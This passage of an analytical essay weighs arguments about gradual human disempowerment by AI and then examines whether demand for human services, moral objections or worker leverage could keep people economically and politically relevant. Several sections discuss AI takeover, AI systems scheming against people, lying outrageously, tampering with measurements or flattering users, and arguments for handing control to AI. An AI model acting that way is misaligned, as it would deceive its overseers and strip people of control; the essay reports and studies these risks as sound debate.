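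Kulveit doubts that today's owners will keep their share of wealth through an upheaval. An ordinary investor can buy an index fund, which holds small stakes in many listed companies, but the fund may miss the companies that end up mattering most. Another commenter, standing in for Kulveit, pointed out that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

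However, as another commenter replied, the rules that keep ordinary people out of private companies exclude AI systems at least as firmly. The people who gain are those with access to the best investments. This supports Davidson's forecast of power concentration more than Kulveit's forecast that everyone loses influence.

Kulveit's point about property rights is stronger. Owners keep their wealth only as long as the state protects it. Davidson objects that this is already true, but a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage. If nobody earned a wage, anyone who lost their wealth could go hungry, as a pensioner who loses his pension may today. Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without a new political decision every year, though they would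 still need the state to respect their property.

Mowshowitz thinks that people who own AI systems will not control them for long, because competition will push owners to let the systems pursue their goals alone. This is a good reason to expect owners to stop making decisions, but they could still collect the profits. Mowshowitz also predicts that many people will deliberately make their AI systems fully independent. That would take wealth out of human hands, but competition alone does not explain why anyone would do it.

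Kulveit objects that Davidson treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely determines what people want to buy. He gives the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence right-wing discussion in the United States and, he says, even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that shape tastes. They might not use them wisely, since companies already compete to produce clickbait. Kulveit's example shows that influence doesn't require wealth, but people run those accounts, so it can't show how AI would gain influence that no person holds.

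### Whom an institution's AI serves

The deeper disagreement is about who controls institutions today. Kulveit thinks prime ministers and chief executives often serve the organisations they head, doing what keeps the company growing or the state strong in return for status, money and some power. He expects an AI system that a ministry buys to serve the ministry's interests over the minister's.

Kulveit sees a dilemma for governments. If a government's AI systems serve the state as a whole, no individual has much power over them, and officials end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

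Davidson asked why the people in office would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the paper with Kulveit, made the same point about companies. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they have reason to reject any arrangement that puts a company's mission above their control.

Democracies deliberately limit what their leaders control. Many citizens would want a government's AI systems to obey the law even when the president orders otherwise, because that protects them from a coup. But this also leaves fewer people who can redirect the systems if the law itself leads to bad outcomes. Making AI loyal to institutions therefore guards against power concentration but does less to keep people in control, unless voters and legislators can still change the rules the systems follow.

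### Kings and aristocrats

Kulveit and Duvenaud both compare future owners and leaders to British monarchs, whose once real authority is now mostly formal. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit traces it to customs collectors of about the thirteenth century, when kings had a large say in taxes and could spend the money. The king no longer has either power. Parliament's bills still need royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

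A commenter replied to Kulveit that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and James II both defied Parliament; Charles lost a civil war and was executed, and James was deposed. The American colonies broke away after a dispute over taxes, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. The commenter thought the closest equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force and other governments then surrendering, which is much more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

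The same commenter saw a better parallel in persuasion. Kings and nobles read witty, eloquent writers such as Voltaire, and some of these rulers came to believe that they should share power. If AI systems produced most of the world's entertainment, they might likewise persuade people to hand power to AI. But the French court may have tolerated Voltaire's opinions because the writers who flattered it weren't as funny. AI could make every side's case equally entertaining, so the case for human control might stay competitive even if only a small share of the world's AI writers argued for it.

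The history also suggests why those monarchs had to yield. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he needed money for a war, and Parliament could withhold it. AI systems that do what their operators want would not bargain in this way. The monarchy is good evidence that formal authority can outlast real authority by centuries, but it is weaker evidence that power can pass from all people to obedient machines, because the people who took the kings' power had demands of their own.

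Duvenaud told Wiblin that the English aristocracy is another warning. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and he believes they even became slightly poorer. Some became much richer, such as the Duke of Bridgewater, who owned coal mines and built a canal to carry the coal to Manchester. But as a class they lost ground to factory owners and financiers. This shows that old owners can lose out to new ones, though in this case the new owners were also people.

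### If everyone has an AI representative

Greenblatt argues that people would keep control if engineers could make an AI system faithfully serve one person (single-single alignment) without making it much more expensive or less capable. People already own nearly everything, and each could have an AI representative as capable as any rival's, so they could keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with.

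Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that people with equally capable aligned AI systems could copy any plan a misaligned system could use to gain influence. He gives an example of what happens if people try less hard. Suppose misaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it in gaining future influence, while people have 99% and invest only a tenth of it. The AI then invests 1 unit for every 9.9 that people invest, so it ends up with about 9% of future influence instead of 1%, and people keep about 91%.

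One critic answered by imagining two competing teams of people and AI. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second does the same, but insists that its human members stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the critic expected the first team to win and its human members to lose control. Greenblatt replied that the second team's AI could compete in exactly the same way, as long as it let the people decide later how to use what it gained. It would also have to keep them alive, but he estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's current output.

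The reply works only if keeping people in charge costs little or has only a one-time cost. Suppose two economies start with equal wealth, and only one keeps people in charge. If this costs it a tenth of its wealth once, and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps about 47% of their combined wealth forever. If this instead slows its growth to 9% a year while the other economy grows at 10%, its share falls to about 29% after a century and 1% after five.

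Greenblatt expects the disadvantage of keeping people in control to come mostly once, from solving alignment. He illustrated this with a race between two AI companies, one of which doesn't care whether people keep control. The careful company starts somewhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If engineers have already solved alignment, it wins half the time. If they haven't, it spends a month on safety, with an even chance of success. It then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and it keeps control of its AI in half of those cases. Its chance of winning with its AI under control therefore falls from one in two to one in six. Greenblatt considers this a serious loss, but calls it a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment.

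His critic expects careful developers to remain at a disadvantage. Even if a new system is aligned, people need strong evidence of that before they can responsibly trust it, and gathering the evidence takes time. A rival that releases each new system as soon as it seems fine will always be faster.

Greenblatt claims only that some people would remain in control, and he does not promise that most people will do well. He thinks wars, bioweapons and seizures of power are plausible, and that nearly everyone might lose their job. Another participant in the discussion concluded that a handful of people might end up ruling and supporting everyone else, and asked whether anybody should be happy with that.

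### What would have to go wrong first

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, commented on the original post that he considered power concentration more likely than complete disempowerment. He named three conditions that would make the full scenario much less likely:

- AI systems do not lie outrageously or tamper with measurements if their creators want to prevent it.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially the right to own property, before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
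- People never reach a point where a war that could destroy humanity, or go on forever, seems like a good idea.

Roger was not certain that these conditions would last. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing people would secretly scheme against them, and perhaps a 10% chance that it would lie outrageously without scheming. He also agreed that if any of the conditions failed, the feedback between the economy, culture and the state would make it hard to restore. But he thought such a failure would be disastrous for many other reasons, so it might be better to protect the conditions directly.

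One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions failing completely. For example, a company can manipulate its customers without lying, and the threat of war can push governments into reckless choices even if war never comes. The co-author expected the condition on rights to weaken first, because companies will have reasons to give AI systems control over money and decisions even while the law does not recognize those systems as owners.

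Roger accepted that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, but they still get paid, and he asked what would make them lose their purchasing power. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed starving people instead of building golden statues to AI. He couldn't think of a believable story in which every group of people lost, and he asked the paper's authors for one.

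Davidson tried to write a scenario in which everyone loses influence. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete using AI systems that do not seek power but are not fully aligned either. To keep up, competitors have to use systems that divert more than 99% of their output to worthless purposes of their own. People adopt ideologies that excuse the waste. Governments cannot agree to stop because no bloc will let another's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a deal.

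He found the story coherent but unlikely. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, millions of them could work on improving alignment at over a hundred times human speed, so the problem should shrink. If they were sabotaging that work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He acknowledged that AI might stay between these two cases, for instance if alignment became harder as the systems and their tasks grew more complex.

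### Advice that people don't want

Most of these objections assume that people will ask AI systems for good advice and follow it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that they will. He argues that an AI system built to satisfy people's preferences will not supply wisdom that they lack and don't want, which he calls a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom".

Byrnes doubts that better AI advisers would have made any difference to Hugo Chávez, the Venezuelan president who imposed price controls. Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who Byrnes thinks would have advised against the controls. In a bureaucracy, officials may ask the wrong questions. Byrnes describes American officials who in effect prevented people from testing for COVID early in the pandemic. They didn't need AI to know that this was a bad result. If they had consulted an obedient AI system, a junior official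 would have asked what the standard procedure was, a senior one would have asked which decision was least likely to cause embarrassment, and the system would have answered them.

Developers could instead build AI that steers people towards what they would want on reflection. Byrnes thinks this might help, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. They would have designed the system to change people's minds, so it would be hard to say that its users were in control.

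A commenter replied that people who take good advice will keep their influence, so if only 1% listen, humanity might lose 99% of its influence over the future, but not all of it. Byrnes answered that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone takes part. If half of all companies let their AI representatives negotiate a treaty on human oversight and the other half ignore it, the companies that signed will still face competitors with less oversight.

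Davidson also considered the possibility that AI companies could build truthful systems but wouldn't sell them. Customers might prefer flattery, governments might want AI that justified their actions, and the companies might come to believe their own reassurances. Some evidence supports the point about customers. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations that could distort their judgement. Davidson found this possibility more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions. A company's staff would also have good reasons to want a truthful version for themselves.

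### Could handing over control be good?

Davidson also questions whether people should try to keep control. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them make major decisions to leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. If AI is well aligned, he thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He cares about whether decisions are good for people and are what they would have wanted, and he thinks AI might be better at both. He would want strong evidence of deep alignment before handing over control.

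Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned with. A child's guardian may decide well, but somebody has to choose the guardian and be able to dismiss them. A council that lets an AI system write its budget gives up less if it can take the job back after the next election, which it can do only if somebody still knows how to write a budget. Davidson's case is therefore much easier to accept if people can reverse the handover.

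Some people would accept even a permanent handover. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wrote that human disempowerment is fine if a better and smarter system replaces people. Mowshowitz thinks such a succession could go well but would be very hard to arrange, particularly if people lost control by accident. Duvenaud would leave the choice to people, who could still create other kinds of minds and give them most of the universe if they kept control. Otherwise, competition would determine the outcome, perhaps in a way that nobody would have endorsed.

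This value judgement strongly affects Duvenaud's estimate of a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100. He counts futures in which some people are technically alive, for instance as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. The estimate also includes AI takeovers. In the future he considers most likely, people gradually lose some influence before alignment fails or a faster takeover finishes the process.

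His main reason is competition. He thinks every species in history has had to evolve into something its ancestors would have found alien, or die out. Humans would have to be the first species to escape this, and he expects growth for its own sake to win. Wiblin asked how the estimate would change if Duvenaud considered a future full of competing intelligent beings to be good. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5–10%, roughly the chance he gives to a single lasting power that rules by mostly wrong values. So at least 60 percentage points of his estimate depend on whether one thinks the winners of that competition would be worth having.

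### Which premises are in dispute

The two sides disagree about whether the people at the top would keep their leverage. Neither side's argument relies on ordinary people keeping theirs once AI can do their work.

One disputed premise is that company owners and government leaders can redirect their institutions' AI when it matters. Davidson and Greenblatt think such people will notice a threat to their own power and act on it. Kulveit thinks institutions already constrain their leaders more than the leaders constrain them, and that AI will serve the institutions.

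Another is the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge. If it is small, or a one-time setback, someone can keep control even in fierce competition. If it lasts as long as the competition does, those who keep people in charge lose ground every year. Neither side has measured this disadvantage for AI that can do all human work, because no such AI existed when they wrote.

Greenblatt and Davidson expect powerful people to want the truth from their AI advisers, but Byrnes doubts that these people will ask the right questions. Davidson also expects powerful people to find it fairly easy to make deals with one another, while Duvenaud doubts that cooperation will be easy enough to stop a race that nobody wants.

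## How far demand for human involvement can go

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas gives a reason to think that ordinary people could stay economically important even once AI can do their work. Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argues that even if machines could produce nearly everything people now produce, many people would still have jobs because customers would pay to have a human involved.

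Imas's opening example is Starbucks. A machine can easily make a cup of coffee, and for years the company cut staff and automated its stores. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive said customers stayed because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats. This is one company's account of its own strategy, but it shows what Imas means by the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying.

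Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, that artists and performers were "red herrings". He has in mind nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff, whose sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three in ten workers. But customers currently often get a person because no machine can do the job, so the figure doesn't show how many would insist on a person if they had a choice.

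### Why spending could move towards people

The argument depends on income elasticity, which is the percentage change in how much of something people buy divided by the percentage change in their income, with prices unchanged. If incomes rise by 10% and people buy 5% more food, the income elasticity of food is 0.5. If they buy 15% more restaurant meals, the income elasticity of restaurant meals is 1.5. Anything with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of spending as people get richer.

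Farming shows how automation can move jobs. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. Economists call this movement of spending and work between sectors structural change.

Cheaper food affects spending by lowering the price of food relative to other things (the price effect) and by leaving people richer overall (the income effect). Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated the two using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. They concluded that income effects explained "the bulk" of structural change within countries, and Imas puts their estimate at over 75%. In their model, the income effect doesn't fade as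 people become rich.

If AI makes most goods cheap, people will again have money left over, and Imas expects them to spend much of it in the relational sector. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was wider for dining out, entertainment and education. He also thinks people want some things because others want them and can't have them, an idea he takes from the French thinker René Girard. That desire depends on comparison with other people, so more wealth never fully satisfies it.

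Historical evidence shows that richer people buy more services. But until recently most services needed a human, so the evidence can't separate a preference for human teachers, for example, from a preference for good teaching.

Even if Imas is right, workers' share of the economy could shrink while their pay grows. Suppose a country's income rises from 100 to 300 after automation, with prices held constant. People spend 40% of the new income on relational services, workers receive 80% of that spending, and nobody earns wages for making anything else.

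| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Spending on relational services | – | 120 |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 96 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 204 |
| Labour share | 60% | 32% |

Workers earn 60% more than before, but labour's share of income almost halves. To keep that share at 60%, people would have to spend three-quarters of their income on relational services. Workers' pay would fall below its original level only if less than a quarter of spending went to relational services.

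Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. He also says that his argument works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that make goods for export could lose their customers to automated factories before their own people can afford many relational services.

The example also doesn't specify who the customers are. If a few people own the machines, most of the 204 goes to them, and they have limited time to use services such as teaching, massage and table service. The relational sector could grow this large only if the income from automation were spread widely, or if a few rich people employed enormous numbers of staff.

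### What people pay for a human maker

People can easily say they value human work, so experiments with real money are more informative. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, varying how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks people see AI work as reproducible however many copies exist.

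Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay. In both accounts, exclusivity added more value when the artist was human. But this kind of premium depends on other people going without, so it can support a painter or a tailor but not a council service like bin collection, which everyone receives.

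*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that even slight AI involvement lowered bids disproportionately in Mandel and Imas's auctions, as if it had contaminated the work. If buyers generally react this way, artists will lose much of the premium for human-made work as soon as they use AI for a small part of a job.

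In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no human premium at all in a market for computer games. Participants started with a plain game resembling Tetris or Pong and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI model wrote the instructions in one attempt, without testing the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. The payment rules gave them a reason to answer honestly.

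In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. The researchers later recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. Buyers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's. Before seeing what the AI could do, amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17.

To measure the human premium, the researchers told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know and 6.0 cents among those who did, so the human label was worth about 0.8 cents, which could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no clear difference either. With a premium this small, both firms in the earlier two-firm competition game would still delegate.

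These results don't rule out a premium for other goods. Buyers played each game briefly and never met its designer. An AI agent had also written the code for every game, including the "human" ones, so if AI involvement lowers a product's value to buyers, the "human" games may have lost their premium before anyone read the label. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers would pay extra for a human to direct an AI, which is already a common way to work, and found that they did not.

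People can also overestimate how much they care about human involvement. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people part of a short story, labelled as human or AI writing, and asked how much money and effort they would give to read the rest. Participants thought less of the story when it was labelled as AI writing, but they offered as much money and effort to finish reading it. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for an AI story (Stuff, 2025).

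All these experiments concern products people make. McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish the value of a product's human origin from two other reasons to pay a person. A therapist's patient may want the attention of someone who has chosen to care. A lawyer's client may want someone who can be sued or struck off if the advice is bad. We can learn little about the strength of either reason from a taste for hand-thrown pots. Licensing laws also protect many lawyers and doctors regardless of what their customers prefer.

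McGurk and Khachaturov expect human work to sell at a high premium but suspect it may provide a living for few people. They also doubt that the premium will always reach the person doing the work. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the world's care work, and an agency could charge a high price for human carers while paying them little.

### Trammell's doubts

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects the taste for human services to slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he nevertheless begins with a model in which that taste wins. A person's satisfaction in the model is

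10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, L is the amount of human service, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 points of satisfaction and human service at most 1, so people in this model care much more about what machines make. But each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction than the one before. The number of machines can grow without limit, while there is at most one worker for each person. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would add, so the price of machine-made goods eventually falls faster than their quantity grows.

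With one unit of human service per person, spending divides like this:

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to human service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell thinks the model fails because it assumes machines never make anything new. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who notices that people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, and predicts that they will eventually spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

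Trammell gives a version of the formula in which inventions raise the most that machine-made goods can add to satisfaction. If that maximum rises in step with the supply of machine-made goods, the share spent on human service falls from 50% when each person has one unit of those goods to 9% at ten units and 1% at a hundred. The result therefore depends on how quickly AI can invent things that people want.

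Imas reasonably answers the comparison with singers by pointing out that care, education and hospitality are far bigger than the performing arts. But Trammell thinks teaching and nursing have remained large mainly because nobody could build a machine to do them. When Patel interviewed the two economists together in June, Imas agreed that workers' share of income could fall to zero if machines kept offering new things quickly enough and human services did not. He said economists lack the data to settle the question, and he wants researchers to ask customers what they would pay to keep a human in each part of a service.

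Human services also take up the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as machines provide better ways to spend it. Trammell points out that people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it were free. Similarly, spending an evening at a live play would mean missing some better entertainment that AI may invent. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that people could therefore choose the human touch less and less even if they still value it.

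He also questions whether people who like human services will keep most of the money. Some rich people never seem to have enough capital, perhaps because they want to explore space or live for centuries. They save more than people who would rather hire a chef, so their share of wealth grows, and their investments increasingly determine what the economy produces. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends its money on data centres.

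Imas replied that tycoons have usually wanted other people's admiration and ended up buying things or building libraries. They also die, and their heirs often squander the money. He told Patel that his argument would change a lot if people could live forever.

### Jobs that people would refuse to automate

A customer who prefers a human may still accept a machine if the price is low enough, but someone who thinks automating the job is wrong may refuse at any price and want to stop others from automating it too. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a 2025 survey of 2,357 American adults in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to tell these attitudes apart. Each participant rated some of 940 occupations, first considering AI as it was at the time and then an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply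 than people.

Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with existing AI, and 58% if the AI were better and cheaper. Much of the resistance was about quality and price, and would presumably weaken as AI improved. But participants still ruled out automating 12% of the occupations because they found it morally repugnant. They did not support automating the remaining 30% or so, but had no absolute objection to it.

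*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, lists average repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
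| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

The judges' score suggests that some people want humans to exercise public authority as well as provide comfort and care. Transportation planners also make decisions that affect thousands of people, but their work is impersonal, and participants had little objection to replacing them.

Moral objections can lead to bans, which protect jobs in a way that a human premium can't. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, even though some buyers and sellers would willingly trade. A similar ban on automated childcare would bind every nursery, so none could gain an advantage by replacing its staff. But calling something repugnant in a survey requires no sacrifice, and Friis and Riley's participants had never been offered cheap, excellent childcare by a robot.

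The 12% is also a share of occupations, not jobs, so it could cover much more or less than 12% of workers. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people wanted to protect tended to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Public objections would therefore do less to protect many of the lowest-paid workers.

Younger people may object less to AI replacing human workers. In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Boston University's *Survey* (2022) found that openness to AI replacing judges, spiritual advisers and several other workers was more than 30 percentage points higher among Americans aged 18 to 34 than among those aged 55 and over. Younger people might become more cautious as they age or keep their current views.

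### Chess players and lift operators

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. But people still prefer to watch humans play. Trammell, despite his doubts, notes in his essay for Forethought that people spend more in total on watching humans play chess than on watching bots. Stronger machines don't spoil the contest for them, just as people still enjoy marathons even though motorcycles are faster than runners.

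Chess players have lost some authority, however, because commentators and players now use a computer to check whether a grandmaster's move was good. The audience's preference for human players provides the money, but players still choose their own moves during a game only because the rules forbid them to consult a computer and organisers search for cheats.

Lift operators had no such protection. They opened the doors, stopped the car level with the floor and often greeted passengers by name. Automatic lifts had existed since about 1900, but many passengers were nervous of them. In September 1945, lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike and brought much of Manhattan's business to a halt for several days. The strike gave building owners a strong reason to replace operators, and manufacturers reassured passengers with emergency telephones and stop buttons. Within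 a few decades, only a few operators remained, in expensive or old-fashioned buildings.

The economist James Bessen found in 2016 that lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census that automation had eliminated. This is encouraging for workers in general, since machines usually take over only part of a job. But the operators' friendliness wasn't enough to preserve their jobs, because most passengers only wanted to reach their floor.

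Companies automated the work of telephone operators more slowly. Imas told Patel that it took them about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, although the technology already existed. The operators found other jobs, mostly at lower pay. Workers displaced by AI may likewise find jobs in the relational sector, as carers or hosts, and still be worse off.

### Could relational workers stop anything?

New York's lift operators had leverage when they went on strike in 1945 because other people couldn't get to work without them. Fernando Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* that workers in Imas's relational sector would have no such leverage, even if everyone found a job there. If all the podcasters, fitness instructors, personal chefs and craft brewers went on strike, the automated factories, lorries and armies would keep running.

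Borretti sums up his theory in a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

The double arrow means "if and only if". A group has power, in the sense of a say in how its state is run, exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be able to threaten the state, either with force or by withholding work the state can't do without, and its members must be able to act together. He applies this to several groups:

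| Group | Force or vital work? | Can its members coordinate? | Power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval peasants | Yes, they grew the food | No, most were scattered and illiterate | No |
| Workers in modern democracies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet workers | Yes | No, because of censorship and surveillance | No |
| Relational workers after AGI | No | No, because AI can watch everyone | No |

Borretti admits that the formula has trouble with some cases. Rich countries did not become less democratic as they moved from factory work to services, although the formula might seem to predict that they would. He answers that the remaining workers outside services still protect everyone else. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, but strikes in the other 20% can paralyse the country. He dislikes this answer because it is hard to falsify. It implies that democracies could look healthy until machines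 took over the last vital jobs, and only then collapse.

He also mentions priests, who have often had power without fighting or doing vital work. They deserve more attention than he gives them, because they are relational workers and clergy had the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's survey. In 1077 the German king Henry IV stood outside the castle of Canossa in winter to beg forgiveness from Pope Gregory VII, who had excommunicated him. Gregory couldn't have defeated Henry's army, but German princes were using the excommunication as a reason to abandon their king, so Henry needed it lifted. People can therefore gain power by influencing those who have force, which the formula leaves out. That influence would be much weaker if the soldiers were machines that priests couldn't influence.

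On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women refused to do paid work, housework or childcare for a day. Schools and nurseries closed, many fathers had to take their children to work, and parliament passed an equality law the next year. Much of the women's work was relational, and stopping it disrupted the whole country, partly because employers needed the fathers at work. If machines did the fathers' jobs, a childcare strike would exhaust parents without stopping production.

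A nurses' strike would also do less harm if machines could do everything medical. Today patients can die if nurses leave the ward. With machines, patients would lose the comfort of a human presence but would still get their treatment. The relational sector by definition provides something that people want from other people, so a strike there would hurt those customers first and might hardly affect a government that relied on machines.

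Borretti concludes that people in this position would have "no material power whatever", but they would have some if they still had money. In the earlier example of the country whose income rises to 300, workers receive 96. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of its revenue falls from 60% to 32%, and losing that revenue would still hurt the government. Workers could also boycott companies that sell to them. But the automated part of the economy, worth 180, would keep running during a strike, and much of the workers' income would come from owners who could stop hiring them.

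If his prediction fails, Borretti thinks the most likely reason is that institutions simply keep going. Retired people in Western countries already have power without jobs or weapons, because the people who do have jobs and weapons don't want chaos. He thinks democracy would be fragile on those terms, because it would survive out of habit after the state had stopped needing its voters.

Even a successful relational sector would not guarantee that people make the decisions. Imas told Patel about a future doctor whose work had all been automated except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. Patients might pay extra for this doctor, and the job would count as relational, but an AI system would have made the diagnosis. A hospital could therefore employ thousands of such doctors and still not be human-run.

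Some jobs combine a human presence with real authority. If the law requires a human judge's decision, judges can refuse to endorse a machine's draft, and a strike would stop the courts even if a machine could write equally good judgments. Trammell told Patel that he expects such requirements for judges, jurors and legislators to be temporary, because states with more efficient AI-run political systems would probably outcompete the rest. The public's strong objection to automating judges is a reason to expect resistance, but it will protect the requirement only if voters can still make legislators act on it.

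## Waste collection and power generation: who runs them, and why

Waste collection and power generation look like poor examples of essential institutions that will stay human-run, although people who expect this often cite them. Customers' preference for human service is strongest where they meet the person serving them. Most people never meet a power station operator, and many are at work or asleep when the bin lorry comes. Yet people still do much of the work in both services, so something other than customers' preference may be keeping them there. It could be a technical obstacle, which will weaken as machines improve, or a law, which will stay in force until somebody changes it.

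### From a crew to a single driver

Collecting rubbish involves planning a route, driving it, lifting the bins, sorting the contents and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Machines have taken over these tasks at very different speeds.

Waste collection began automating the lifting of bins in 1969, without AI, when Scottsdale, Arizona, introduced the first automated side loader. This truck needs only a driver, who works a mechanical arm from the cab. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2011) described recycling crews in which one worker drove while at least one other got out at each stop and emptied the bins into the truck. The arm needs standard bins with space around them and a kerb free of parked cars, so it suits suburbs much better than old city centres.

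Companies are now trying to get round that limit. Wallace (2026), in *Kollekt uses NYC as launching pad for automated multifamily collection*, reports that a firm with German backers is starting a side-loading service for New York apartment buildings. Duggan (2026), in *DSNY Eyes Top-Loading Garbage Trucks For Better Curbside Waste Collection*, reports that the city's sanitation department is also considering trucks that load containers from above. Both designs mechanise the lifting but still need a driver.

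Software already plans many waste collection routes, and the large American haulers are spending heavily to extend its role. At an industry summit in June 2026, Waste Connections said it would spend $100 million on AI through 2027. Wallace and Quinn (2026), in *Waste industry leaders increasingly adopt AI for routing, pricing, safety*, report that four competitors also presented AI strategies.

Magnets, screens and optical scanners separate most of the recycling in sorting plants, and people pick out what the machines miss. Robots with cameras and suction grippers now do some of this picking. AMP, a Colorado company and one of the main suppliers, says its robots can make about 80 picks a minute, roughly twice as many as a person. But when hoses, bed sheets or fairy lights get wrapped around the machinery, a worker has to stop the line and cut them out.

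Driverless vehicles have made the least progress in collection itself. On 30 November 2026, Brussels began a year-long trial to see whether autonomous electric vans could help with deliveries and waste collection. The trial has two vans (The Brussels Times, *Brussels becomes testing ground for self-driving delivery and rubbish vans*, 2026). In Arizona, the waste company WM runs one autonomous bulldozer at a landfill and plans to add remote-controlled machines (Quinn, *WM expands autonomous equipment plans at Arizona landfill*, 2026). Driverless street sweepers are further along, and the Chinese company WeRide operates some in China and Singapore. Sweeping is easier to automate than bin collection because a sweeper moves slowly along a fixed route and doesn't have to lift anything.

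People still handle the exceptions, such as a bin that has tipped over or is blocked by a car, or a gas cylinder thrown in with the bottles. British councils also offer "assisted collections", in which the crew fetches the bin of a resident who is too frail to move it. A side loader's arm can't go up the garden path, so the driver has to get out or the council has to send someone else.

### Who runs the power system

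Electricity supply depends more heavily on automation, and has done for decades, because supply and demand must match from one second to the next.

| Task | Who or what does the work | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which plants run (dispatch) | Optimisation software, often every five minutes | The market rules, safety margins and overrides |
| Balancing supply and demand between those runs | Automatic control signals | The limits within which the system operates |
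| Running a gas or coal plant | Control systems, with operators watching | When to start, stop or reduce output if something looks wrong |
| Running hydro, wind and solar sites | Control systems, often with nobody on site | Operators in a distant control centre step in when needed |
| Maintenance | Technicians | What to repair and when, often with software's advice |
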